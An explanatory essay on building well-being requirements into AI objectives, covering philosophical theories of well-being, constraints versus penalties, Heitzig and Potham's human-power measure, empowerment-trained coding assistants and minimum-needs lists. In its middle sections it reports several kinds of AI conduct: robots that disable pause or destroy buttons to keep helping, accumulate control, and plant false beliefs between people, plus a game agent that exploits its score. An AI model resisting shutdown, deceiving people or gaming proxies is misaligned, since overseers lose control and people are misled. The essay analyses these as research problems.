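# Can the requirements of well-being be built into an AI objective without fixing what a good life is?

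## Well-being, objectives and constraints: the terms of the question

In philosophy, a person's well-being is what is good for that person. An AI system's objective is the quantity or rule that training or planning uses to select the system's behaviour. Anyone who wants AI to benefit people has to connect the two, and the most direct way is to pick a theory of well-being and build it into the objective. Several researchers instead ask whether an objective can secure the conditions that a good life needs, for everyone and over time, while leaving open which life is good.

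The main reason given for not building a theory of the good life into an AI objective is that people disagree about what a good life is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Building a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on those who reject it, and Gabriel thinks this could end in domination even if the doctrine were true. The alternative is to rely on structural requirements, which are conditions on people's options, on minimum levels, on distribution or on persistence over time that don't specify which life is best. An example is "everyone can see a doctor". A theory of the good, by contrast, makes claims about what well-being ultimately consists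 in and how its parts rank, such as "the contemplative life is the best one".

### What well-being might consist in

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows this division but warns that it can hide other ways of classifying the theories.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. This seems to imply that a barely sentient oyster with some faint pleasure has a better life than a fulfilled human, provided the oyster lives long enough. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by adding quality as a third measure, but critics have long replied that this introduces a value other than pleasantness. The better-known objection is Robert Nozick's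 experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they value most, such as those of writing a great novel, without their knowing that they are on it. Many people think they would lose something by plugging in, and a hedonist has to explain that reaction away.

On a desire theory, a person is better off to the extent that they get what they want. The novelist on the machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so that desire is unsatisfied. Economists came to favour this family of theories because people's choices reveal their preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and harder still to compare between people. A desire theorist has to decide which desires count. If the theorist adds up every satisfied desire in a life, then Derek Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong and easily satisfied craving each morning,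 makes its user's life better. If the theorist instead gives priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, then a young man who has lived in a monastery since childhood, and chooses to stay because he cannot picture anything else, does best by staying. Counting only informed desires avoids that conclusion but raises another problem. Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. An informed-desire theorist has to say that counting grass is the best life for her, and some accept this conclusion.

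Objective list theorists count things such as knowledge or friendship as good for a person in their own right. They disagree about what belongs on the list and why. Perfectionists, following Aristotle, say the items belong because they perfect human nature; others see no need for a common explanation. Critics call these theories élitist because they allow that something can benefit a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which friendship, for example, benefits people only when they also enjoy it or want it.

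The three families differ on how well life is going for a contented person whose main desire has failed without her knowing. Suppose that a retired engineer wanted, more than anything, to bring clean water to the village where she was born. She raised the money for a well. It ran dry within a year, but she still believes it works and lives happily among friends. A hedonist would say her life is going as well as it feels. A desire theorist would say it is going worse than she thinks, because her desire is unfulfilled. An objective list theorist's answer would depend on which goods are on the list, since she has friendship but lacks the achievement and the knowledge she thinks she has.

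Suppose she has an AI assistant that reads the village's letters and is meant to promote her well-being. A hedonist designer would have it keep quiet, as long as she is unlikely to find out. A designer who holds a desire theory would have it tell her if she could still pay for repairs. A designer whose list of goods includes knowledge has some reason to have it tell her even when nothing can be done.

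Gabriel thinks that disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, and that most accounts include health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy and relationships. Two theorists can also agree about which things are good and differ only over what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both count enjoyable experiences as good, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because people want them. A designer can list these goods without settling that disagreement, but must still decide how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, and the shared list doesn't help with that decision.

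Holding a theory of well-being does not commit anyone to enforcing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can combine a highly élitist view of what is good for people with a strict ban on interfering in their lives. An AI objective differs from an opinion because the system acts on it.

### States, models, policies and objectives

Suppose a city gives an AI system the job of planning home-care visits for its elderly residents. A state describes the situation at one moment, including who has had a visit, who is ill and which carers are free. A world model gives the probabilities of what happens next, given the present state and what the system and the people around it do. If the planner cancels a visit on Tuesday, its world model gives the probability that the resident will be worse on Wednesday. A policy is the rule the planner uses to choose an action in each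 state. The objective is the standard for ranking policies or plans. The planner's objective might be total reported satisfaction among residents.

An objective can guide a system during training or during planning. In reinforcement learning, the objective shapes the policy during training, as the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In planning, the system uses its world model to predict where its possible actions would lead, and uses the objective to compare those futures. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work in the planning setting. Their robot has a world model, a model of how people would behave if they had different goals, and a score for how much power people have to attain goals. The robot favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, which is called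 soft maximisation. Heitzig and Potham choose this approach because they expect their score to miss some aspects of power, and a system that pushed the score to its limit could make those aspects worse.

Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers cared about. Reported satisfaction is also a proxy, whichever theory of well-being is right.

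### Aspirations, penalties and constraints

The city might also want no resident to be left alone for days. It could include this aim in its arrangements in several ways, and what the planner does will depend on which one the city chooses.

The weakest way to include well-being is as an aspiration, such as a sentence in a code of conduct saying that the system supports human flourishing. Such sentences are common. Gabriel describes a survey of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on principles such as justice and transparency but "substantive divergence" about what the principles mean and how to apply them. He also cites Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that terms like "human flourishing" are too vague to guide action. An aspiration may still influence the people who build the planner, but the planner does not use it to compare plans.

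A penalty is part of the objective. The city could subtract ten points from a plan's score for each resident who goes more than two days without a visit. A plan that leaves one man in a remote house without visits will then score higher than one that includes him if the hours saved add eleven points elsewhere. A constraint that no resident goes more than two days without a visit rules that plan out whatever it gains, and the planner looks for the best plan among those that comply. Moral philosophers know such constraints from theories of rights. Nozick described rights as side-constraints on what anyone may do in pursuit of other aims.

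*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) adds that constraints make accountability easier. A constraint states a level, here two days, so outsiders can check whether the system meets it and can object if someone changes it to four. A penalty has only a weight, and an engineer who lowers it from ten to six also relaxes the requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning. This matters for an objective that is supposed to protect everyone, because the people it fails need a stated commitment they can cite. Whether training can make a system keep to its constraints is a separate and harder question.

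Designers can often use the same quantity as an objective or as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham maximise their measure of human power, but they mention that a designer could optimise something else, provided the measure never falls below its starting value. They also note the risk that no plan meets this condition. If three carers are ill, the city's two-day rule may be impossible to keep, and a constraint alone gives no guidance about whom to fail.

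*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints on what an AI system may do. The paper notes that a system can satisfy all three by refusing a request, so they avoid the problem of impossible constraints. Refusal works because these constraints govern the system's own conduct. The two-day rule instead governs what happens to people, so a planner that does nothing breaks it on the third day. Most structural requirements for well-being also govern what happens to people, so designers cannot rely on refusal to satisfy them.

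### Open in one way, closed in another

The claim that an objective "does not fix what a good life is" can have three meanings. Proposals often satisfy one without the others, so each meaning needs a separate test.

- **Content:** which lives does the objective count as good?
- **Ranking:** how does it weigh one good against another when they conflict?
- **Revisability:** can the people it affects change it?

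Suppose the city lets residents say what they want from a visit. One asks for a bath, another for a game of chess, another for a lift to church, and the planner gives one point for each request that a carer fulfils. This objective is open in content because the city has not decided which requests belong in a good life. But it is closed in ranking because it weights all requests equally, so an hour spent on three short errands scores higher than an hour spent bathing someone who cannot wash alone. If the supplier has also locked the scoring rule for ten years, the objective is closed in revisability.

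A neighbouring city scores only measured contentment, but a residents' council can replace the measure every spring. Its objective is firmly closed in content but open in revisability. There seems to be no single answer to which of the two cities has left the good life open, so content and revisability have to be tested separately.

In philosophy, too, it is possible to say what makes a life go well without saying how to rank those things. T. M. Scanlon holds that success in one's rational aims and good personal relations are among the things that make a life go well. He denies that this amounts to a theory of well-being, because a theory would have to explain what unites such goods and how to compare them, and he doubts that anyone will ever explain this. A person can accept Scanlon's position and decide case by case, but an AI planner that has to choose between thousands of schedules will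 apply some comparison, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

Being able to revise an AI's objective takes more than a legal right to change it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to defend itself against interference, since interference would leave the objective unachieved. Leaving open what people want does not prevent this. Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about which goals people actually have, but in a toy model where it can disable both a pause button and a destroy button, they calculate that it will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives.

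### "For all" and "sustained"

An objective that secures the conditions of well-being for one person at one moment avoids most of the hard choices. Securing them "for all" requires a decision about distribution, because total satisfaction in the city can rise while the man in the remote house gets nothing. A designer has to decide whether to add up benefits, give extra weight to those who have least, or guarantee everyone some level. Heitzig and Potham choose a score that rises when power passes from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, so long as the transfer does not reverse their positions. This choice ranks people's claims rather than the goods within a life, and a theory of well-being does not settle it. The designer also has to decide whom "all" includes, and Gabriel asks whether the interests of people not yet born and of animals count.

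"Sustained" can refer to a single life, to generations, or to the resources that both depend on. The planner could keep its two-day rule all year by wearing out the carers, and have none left the next year. Philosophers disagree about whether only the total well-being in a life matters. Some think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even when the totals are equal. The weight that a forward-looking objective gives to later times implies some answer to such questions. Heitzig and Potham use one parameter for how much the future counts and another for how strongly to prefer an even path. People also change what they want as they age, and an AI system that serves them for years may contribute to those changes.

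The proposals fall into five groups. Heitzig and Potham would protect people's capabilities, an idea they take from the economist Amartya Sen, who uses the word for a person's real freedom to do or be something they may value. Others would guarantee a minimum and leave the rest open. Gabriel is sympathetic to a version based on human rights, which could include entitlements to food, shelter, health care and education, but he does not adopt it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would use normative standards that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. The remaining two groups reject the aim of building in well-being without fixing what a good life is. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want human flourishing to be a primary criterion of success for AI. Kazeev and Phan also ask designers to commit themselves openly,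 though what they would fix is competence within their three constraints, and they deny that this is a "thick theory of the good". The last group would keep well-being out of the objective altogether. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025), which builds on work by Max Harms, proposes AI models whose only objective is to empower a designated human to guide and correct them.

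## Protecting what people are able to do

Amartya Sen developed the capability approach because he thought that neither income nor satisfaction shows how well people's lives are going. He distinguishes capabilities from functionings, which are the things a person actually does and is. His best-known example compares a person who is fasting with one who has nothing to eat. Their functionings are the same, but only the person fasting could eat, and Sen thinks this makes a large difference to how well off they are.

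The approach suits a designer who does not want to choose anyone's life for them. The city's care planner could make sure a resident can get to church and to the chess club, and let her decide whether to go to either. The approach also avoids a weakness of satisfaction scores, which is that people who have had few options for years often stop wanting what they cannot have, so a survey may find them content although their capabilities are poor. Counting what people own doesn't show what they are able to do either, because a bicycle gives no mobility to someone who cannot ride.

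An AI system that protects capabilities needs a way to determine which ones count. Alex John London and Hoda Heidari base their account of AI ethics on the capability approach, but Heitzig and Potham object that it requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people and a list of fundamental capabilities, which is hard to compile. They prefer a system that counts goals of every kind.

They give three reasons for not guessing which goals a person has. People's goals change, different goals can explain the same behaviour, and any prediction of them is uncertain. In an assistance game, a common model of helpful AI, the assistant starts out unsure what the person wants and learns it from what she does. This assumes that there is a true answer to learn. Suppose a resident asks for a lift to her sister's house three Tuesdays in a row. An assistant that infers that she wants to see her sister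 may book the same trip every week. If the sisters then quarrel, an assistant that has only kept a car free on Tuesdays will have served her better.

### Measuring control

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, which they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's next few actions can carry about the state that follows:

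$$\max_{p(a)} \mathrm{MI}(a; s')$$

Here $a$ is the sequence of actions, $s'$ is the resulting state, and MI is mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about the state by finding out the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

If each of a lift's eight buttons reliably leads to a different floor, a passenger has 3 bits of empowerment, since 3 bits are enough to pick out one of eight floors. If every button leads to the ground floor, she has none. She also has none if every button leads to a random floor, because knowing which button she pressed doesn't help predict where she will end up. An engineer who mends the lift raises the empowerment of everyone in the building without asking where they are going.

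Researchers who wanted to limit the side effects of AI systems developed related measures. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018, which penalises an agent for putting states of the world out of reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues followed in 2020 with attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other objectives. Heitzig and Potham point out that both measure what the agent can still do. A robot that locks a resident's front door and keeps the key has put nothing out of its own reach. The penalties are also designed to make an agent cautious, so they give it no reason to widen anybody's options.

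Klyubin's measure can describe how much control a person has, but it doesn't directly relate to her goals, and it assumes that she uses her actions perfectly. An assistant that maximised it would keep adding buttons to a lift as long as they led to different floors, even if people could no longer find the right one.

### From goals to bits of power

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world. For example, "being in the library before it closes" is the set of all states in which the resident is there in time. They require every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list of possible goals. The designer otherwise decides which goals to list, and that choice affects how neutral the measure can be.

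For each goal, the system predicts what the person would do if she had that goal, and calculates her capability $C$ to attain it. $C$ is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if events end without her attaining it. Otherwise, $C$ is its average value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. $C$ is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If the resident has an 80% chance of getting to the library in exactly three steps and no chance otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then $C$ is $0.8 \times 0.99^3$, or about 0.78.

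Six axioms limit what $C$ can be:

- **Consequentialism.** $C$ depends only on how likely each course of events is. This rules out extra credit for a goal that the person reaches by her own efforts.
- **Zero grounding.** $C$ is zero only when the goal is out of reach, so a designer cannot round a small chance down to nothing.
- **Upper bound.** $C$ is 1 only when the goal is already attained. A holiday next year cannot count as much as one that has begun, because she may have stopped caring about it by then.
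- **Recursion.** Before the goal is reached, $C$ depends only on how attainable it will be one step later. Two situations with the same prospects get the same score, whatever led up to them.
- **Continuity and increase.** $C$ rises smoothly as those prospects improve, which rules out thresholds such as ignoring any chance below 10%.
- **Independence.** If two situations share a possible outcome, that outcome cannot decide which of them scores higher.

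These axioms leave two functions in the formula unspecified. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest candidates for both and describe this choice as pragmatic.

Under the first axiom, a resident whose carers feed her no matter what she does has full capability for the goal of being fed, just as if she could cook for herself. Her lack of choice shows up only in her capability for the goal of fasting, which is zero. The list must therefore include goals that few people have, such as fasting, for the measure to reflect Sen's distinction between being fed and being able to eat.

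A person's power $I$ combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The parameter $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1 and sets how strongly the measure favours goals she can attain reliably. Seven further axioms lead to this formula.

| Axiom | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Neutrality: power depends on how attainable the goals are and not on which goals they are | Extra weight for worthier goals. Seeing a doctor counts the same as painting the shed |
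| Continuity and increase: power rises whenever any goal becomes more attainable | Goals that count for nothing, and a ceiling above which gains stop counting |
| Independence: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect how they compare | Goals that reinforce each other, such as travel counting for more when one can also get time off |
| Unreachable goals: adding an impossible goal changes nothing | Averaging over the list, which would make people weaker whenever someone thought of another impossible goal |
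| Reliability: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | A preference for spreading chances evenly over many goals |
| Delay invariance: scaling all capabilities down by the same factor does not change how situations compare | Formulas whose verdict could flip because everything took a day longer |
| Additivity: power in two unrelated areas of life adds up | A plain count of options, because counts multiply. Four dinners and eight bus routes make 32 combinations, while 2 bits and 3 bits make 5 |

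The reliability axiom is perhaps the least obvious. It implies that a person who can rely on attaining one of two goals has more power than a person who can rely on neither, even if their chances add up to the same total. With $\zeta = 2$, two goals that are each attainable half the time contribute $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ to the sum, while one attainable 90% of the time and another attainable 10% of the time contribute $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$.

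Two examples show how Heitzig and Potham's measure of power differs from Klyubin's empowerment. Both examples count only final outcomes as goals and ignore delay. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has capability 1 for each, so her power is $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit. Now suppose she chooses between two coin tosses, one of which leads to outcome A or B and the other to C or D. She can give any of the four outcomes a 50% chance by picking the right toss. With $\zeta = 2$ her power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits, the same as if she had one certain outcome and no choice. Klyubin's measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because her action carries one bit of information about the outcome.

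The axioms require only that $\zeta$ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2 because of a symmetry. A person who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If chance picks the outcome regardless of what she does, the formula with $\zeta = 2$ gives exactly minus $\log_2 k$. But that calculation leaves out any goal that her present situation already satisfies. Their coverage requirement requires at least one such goal, and with it her power cannot fall below zero. The case for 2 therefore rests on mathematical neatness, even though the choice affects how the robot behaves.

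### What a robot with this objective would do for one person

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about how their robot would behave. The simplest concerns the length of a menu. The robot offers a person $k$ options, each leading to a different goal, and she sometimes picks the wrong one. Their model of her mistakes gives the option she wants a weight of $e^{\beta}$ and every other option a weight of 1, so a higher $\beta$ (beta) means a more accurate person. Her chance of picking correctly is

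$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

and this is also her capability for each goal. Her power is the logarithm of $k$ times that chance to the power $\zeta$. Adding an option increases the first factor and reduces the second. The two effects balance when $e^{\beta} + k - 1 = \zeta k$, which gives

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 19 options. A menu of five gives her 1.8 bits of power, one of 19 gives 2.4 bits, and one of 100 gives 1.5 bits. A robot that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would keep adding options.

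Nineteen options may still be too many. The person picks what she wants from that menu only 53% of the time, and whenever the best menu for $\zeta = 2$ is long, her accuracy is just above one half. With five options, she would pick what she wanted 83% of the time. Setting $\zeta$ to 3 shortens the menu to nine or ten options and raises her accuracy to about 70%. A higher $\zeta$ than Heitzig and Potham recommend is better for people who would rather have a short menu and pick what they want more often.

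The robot will also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot can act on her first order, or wait until she has given the same order several times in a row, restarting the count if she contradicts herself. Each step of delay lowers her capability by 1%. If the robot acts at once, her capability for each goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, her capability rises to 0.964, because the robot does the wrong thing in about 1% of cases instead of 10%. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay, including restarts after accidental contradictions, outweighs the benefit of avoiding the few remaining errors. So this robot asks once and then obeys. If it never obeyed, she could not achieve either goal through it.

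Commitments matter for a similar reason, since a person can plan better when she knows how the robot will react. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), works through a case with two tasks and two buttons. If the robot binds itself to do A when she presses one button and B when she presses the other, a fully rational person gets whichever she wants and has 1 bit of power. If the robot just does A, she has 0 bits. If it secretly decides what each button does, she has to guess, so each goal has a 50% chance and her power is minus 1 bit, which is less than she would have with no buttons.

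The later paper generalises this. If the person is perfectly rational and the robot maximises fully, the robot never does worse by committing to what it would have done anyway, and it usually does better. If the robot had too few buttons for all the person's goals, it would choose the behaviours that together cover those goals best.

The results about switching the robot off are more worrying. The robot leaves its pause and destroy buttons working only if it expects the person to press them rarely enough. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, she has a power score of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds one point. The robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it is below about 1 in 11 per step. Above that, the help she would lose during pauses outweighs the point she gains from having the button. For the destroy button,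 they approximate the threshold as roughly 1 in 1,000.

The limit on pausing also tightens as the robot becomes more useful. If its help makes five times as much difference, the limit falls to about a fifth of what it was. Someone who pauses a robot often may have good reason to distrust it, but the robot would disable her pause button. The calculation assumes that the robot is right about how much it helps. Heitzig and Potham hope to limit the damage from such errors with soft maximisation, but their proofs about buttons and commitments assume a robot that maximises fully.

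### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham also work out cases in which the robot does things many people would object to. In one, it can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds slightly to her options, but taking it would end nearly all of them. If she can otherwise attain about a hundred goals, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, it will provide the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below one in a million per step. This protects a careless person. But someone who wants the pill is more likely to take it, so wanting it makes the robot less likely to provide it, whatever her reasons.

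In another case the robot gathers power for itself by accident. It opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control separate aspects of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels a person can read. The robot hands the readable ones to the human at once, because that gives her more power. It keeps the others, because handing them over would delay the next box and she could not use them anyway. After a few boxes it controls more of the world than she does. If the next box opens only when someone has flipped the unreadable switches, the robot will flip them.

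The robot may also mislead people about each other. Suppose two neighbours each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, the cooperator has a 33% chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each has a 17% chance. Each neighbour therefore does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. With accurate beliefs, one cooperates and has a 33% chance, while the other refuses and is certain to succeed. If the robot can make each believe that the other will refuse, both will cooperate and each will have a 75% chance. The robot's score is higher when both cooperate, so it has an incentive to create these false beliefs.

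Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts, which would discourage this kind of deception. To discourage dependence on the robot, they suggest making it assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people. They also say it is unclear whether these side effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. This reply seems weak in the case of the neighbours. The purpose of counting options was to let people run their own lives, and here each neighbour makes a decision because the robot has misled them.

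### Experiments with assistants that empower people

The evidence that such an objective produces helpful behaviour comes mostly from small simulations. Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a gridworld, a simple map of squares, with one robot and one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a particular square but could not open the locked door in the way. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal.

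In training, the algorithm first learned how the person would move for each possible goal. Then the robot learned by trial and error, with the person's power as its only reward, $\zeta$ set to 2 and both discount factors at 0.99. Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times with different random seeds, and each time the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so that the person could get through. Stepping aside is a good sign, because the reward has no term for doors or making way. But none of the side effects could occur on this map, because it has only one person, no way to deceive her and no off switch.

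Others had already trained assistants on versions of Klyubin's empowerment. Du and colleagues (2020) estimated empowerment by letting a simulated person act at random and measuring how widely the end states varied. Myers and colleagues (2024) used "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how she actually behaves. A neural network can learn to estimate this from examples, so the method works in larger environments, though the ones tested were still mostly gridworlds and simple video games.

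*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help programmers. Coding assistants often write a long block of code that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and undo. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

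Their method, Empower, takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the rest of the program is, given what comes before the cut. Empower selects the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, about 80% in the main simulations, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that much. The method needs no feedback from users and no guess about what they are trying to build.

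A programmer's empowerment here is the influence of her next piece of text on the finished program, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty about what that text will be. If the text is easy to predict, writing it gives her little control, so she loses little when the assistant writes it for her. But text that is hard to predict can also have little influence. It is hard to predict which of ten names she will give a variable, though the program runs the same way with any of them. Empower therefore finds the places where a programmer is unpredictable, which only partly overlap with the places where her decision matters.

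In the simulated tests, another language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. In each of at most fifty rounds, it could accept or reject a suggestion and then write up to ten tokens (short pieces of text). Ellis and colleagues report that Empower nearly tripled the success rate of a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning, an average increase of 192%. Empower also did better than the baselines when Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer. Gemma had also written all the solutions in the training data, so the main test measures how well an assistant trained on one model's code helps that same model.

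In the study with people, eighteen participants each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One assistant was trained with Empower, using a much looser threshold than in the simulations. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

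| | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 preferred the assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less (p = 0.015). The difference in acceptance was also statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. It is hard to tell whether participants preferred this assistant because it left the important decisions to them, since the baseline's suggestions were almost twice as long and people may just find long suggestions tiresome. A baseline with equally short and infrequent suggestions would have separated the two explanations.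 Preferences, acceptances and deletions also don't measure whether participants could do more with the assistant than without it.

### When a system does what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an assistant does not protect people's options just by doing what they ask. They say most accounts of safe AI treat human intentions as fixed targets for the system to match. But people form their intentions partly in response to their surroundings, which will include the AI system. A system that scores well whenever people approve of its actions can improve its score by solving their problems or by leading them towards problems that are easier to solve. The second way often takes less work, and the system can do it without deceiving people or seeking power.

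People may not notice when their real choices shrink. Mitelut and colleagues review research in psychology and neuroscience which suggests that people can feel in control when they are not. If so, human approval is a poor safeguard, because people can go on approving while they lose real choices.

They illustrate the argument with a series of simulations. In the first, a person chooses at random among four options that give 1, 4, 10 or 100 points with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each averages one point. An AI system watches 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each option's value. Over ten such runs, its estimate was highest for the third option 31% of the time and for the fourth only 18%. These differences come from luck and from the way the system averages recent results.

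The later simulations let the person's own valuations change. When only random outside influences act on them, the person keeps choosing all four options about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI system that recommends the option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation makes that option slightly more attractive. This nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but those partly cancel out, while the nudges tend to go to whichever option is already ahead. By the end, the person almost always chooses the same option. Because that option has become so valuable to them, the person also collects more reward than without the AI system, and a designer who tracked satisfaction would see an improvement.

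When Mitelut and colleagues gave the system access only to the person's original values, the narrowing was slower but still happened. A hard limit on how far the system could shift any option's value largely prevented it. These simulations show how such a feedback loop behaves once it exists, but not that real assistants create one, since the programmers wrote the nudge into the model. An assistant that also introduced people to new options might have the opposite effect.

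Mitelut and colleagues conclude that an AI system should evaluate human agency separately from its other aims. Their proposed objective adds up the value of the goals open to a person and applies a penalty whenever an action makes one of them less valuable or harder to achieve. The penalty makes it harder for gains elsewhere to offset the loss of an option. But the objective includes only goals that promote well-being, and the value of each depends on its long-term contribution to well-being. The system would therefore need a definition of well-being before it could protect anyone's agency.

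Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids that requirement and also removes the incentive that worries Mitelut and colleagues. A robot cannot raise a person's power by making her easier to please, because the formula does not include what she wants. For the same reason, the robot has no incentive to stop her wants from narrowing. In the simulation with the nudge, the person could still have chosen any of the four options, so Heitzig and Potham's score would not have fallen as three of them dropped out of use. The measure would protect her ability to choose those options if she later wanted them again, but not her interest in them.

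Both proposals also require predictions about many possible futures for everyone an action affects. Mitelut and colleagues accept that this takes a lot of computation, and suggest that AI systems start by checking each action against an agreed list of rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

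## Guaranteeing a minimum and leaving the rest open

A list of rights sets a minimum level of certain goods for each person, and the system has no further aim once everyone has that minimum. A score for people's power, by contrast, rises whenever they gain options, so the system always has more to do. Under a list of rights, the city's planner would make sure that every resident eats properly and has some company during the week. It would not need a view about what the best possible week is, because it would not try to provide one. Somebody still has to decide which goods to include and how much of each is enough.

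### Four ways to draw the floor

Rawls started from the premise that people who disagree about how to live still share an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. He concluded that everyone has a claim to primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth. A monk needs liberty and some money to leave his order and become a baker, whichever life is better. Rawls used these goods to compare everyone's share as well as to set a minimum, but a designer could use his list for the minimum alone.

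Sen's objection to judging well-being by what people own applies to primary goods. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives the example of a two-storey house, which is safe shelter for someone with strong legs but becomes dangerous as she grows weaker.

Martha Nussbaum instead describes the minimum as a set of ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She chose them by asking which freedoms are so central that a life without them would not be worthy of human dignity. She needs a test like this because not every capability matters. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) gives the example of the capability to become a hitman. Nussbaum wants governments to secure a threshold level of all ten for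 every citizen, but Ratti and Graves find it unclear what that level is. A planner could not act on "affiliation", for example, until someone decided how much company a person needs.

Len Doyal and Ian Gough base their account of needs on harm. They hold that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and critical autonomy. Health means freedom from chronic disease, disability and cognitive impairment. Autonomy means being able to learn, work, take part in a culture and reflect on it, and enjoy leisure. Anything else counts as a need if going without it would do lasting damage to either of these. Clean water is therefore a need even for someone who doesn't care about her health.

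None of these theories specifies what a planner should deliver. Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, try to fill this gap with a list of material goods that people everywhere should have. A good belongs on the list if it meets a basic need or capability without harming anyone's. It must also be either the only thing that meets some need or the thing that an overwhelming majority prefer in every country where it is available and affordable. The list therefore includes nutrients but no particular diet, because many diets provide them. It could include televisions, if people everywhere prefer them to newspapers. It excludes alcohol, however popular, because alcohol damages health. The list covers the means of social contact but not its success, so someone guaranteed a phone could still have nobody to call.

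Later researchers put numbers on the list. These are some of the amounts that Millward-Hopkins, Fisch-Romito and colleagues (2025), in *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland*, use for one person:

| Good | Amount |
|---|---|
| Food | 2,557 kcal a day |
| Living space | 20 m² |
| Water at home | 50 litres a day, 20 of them heated |
| New clothing | 3.6 kg a year |
| Travel | about 4,000–9,000 km a year |
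| School buildings | 10 m² per pupil |
| Public buildings for leisure, art and culture | 1.6 m² |

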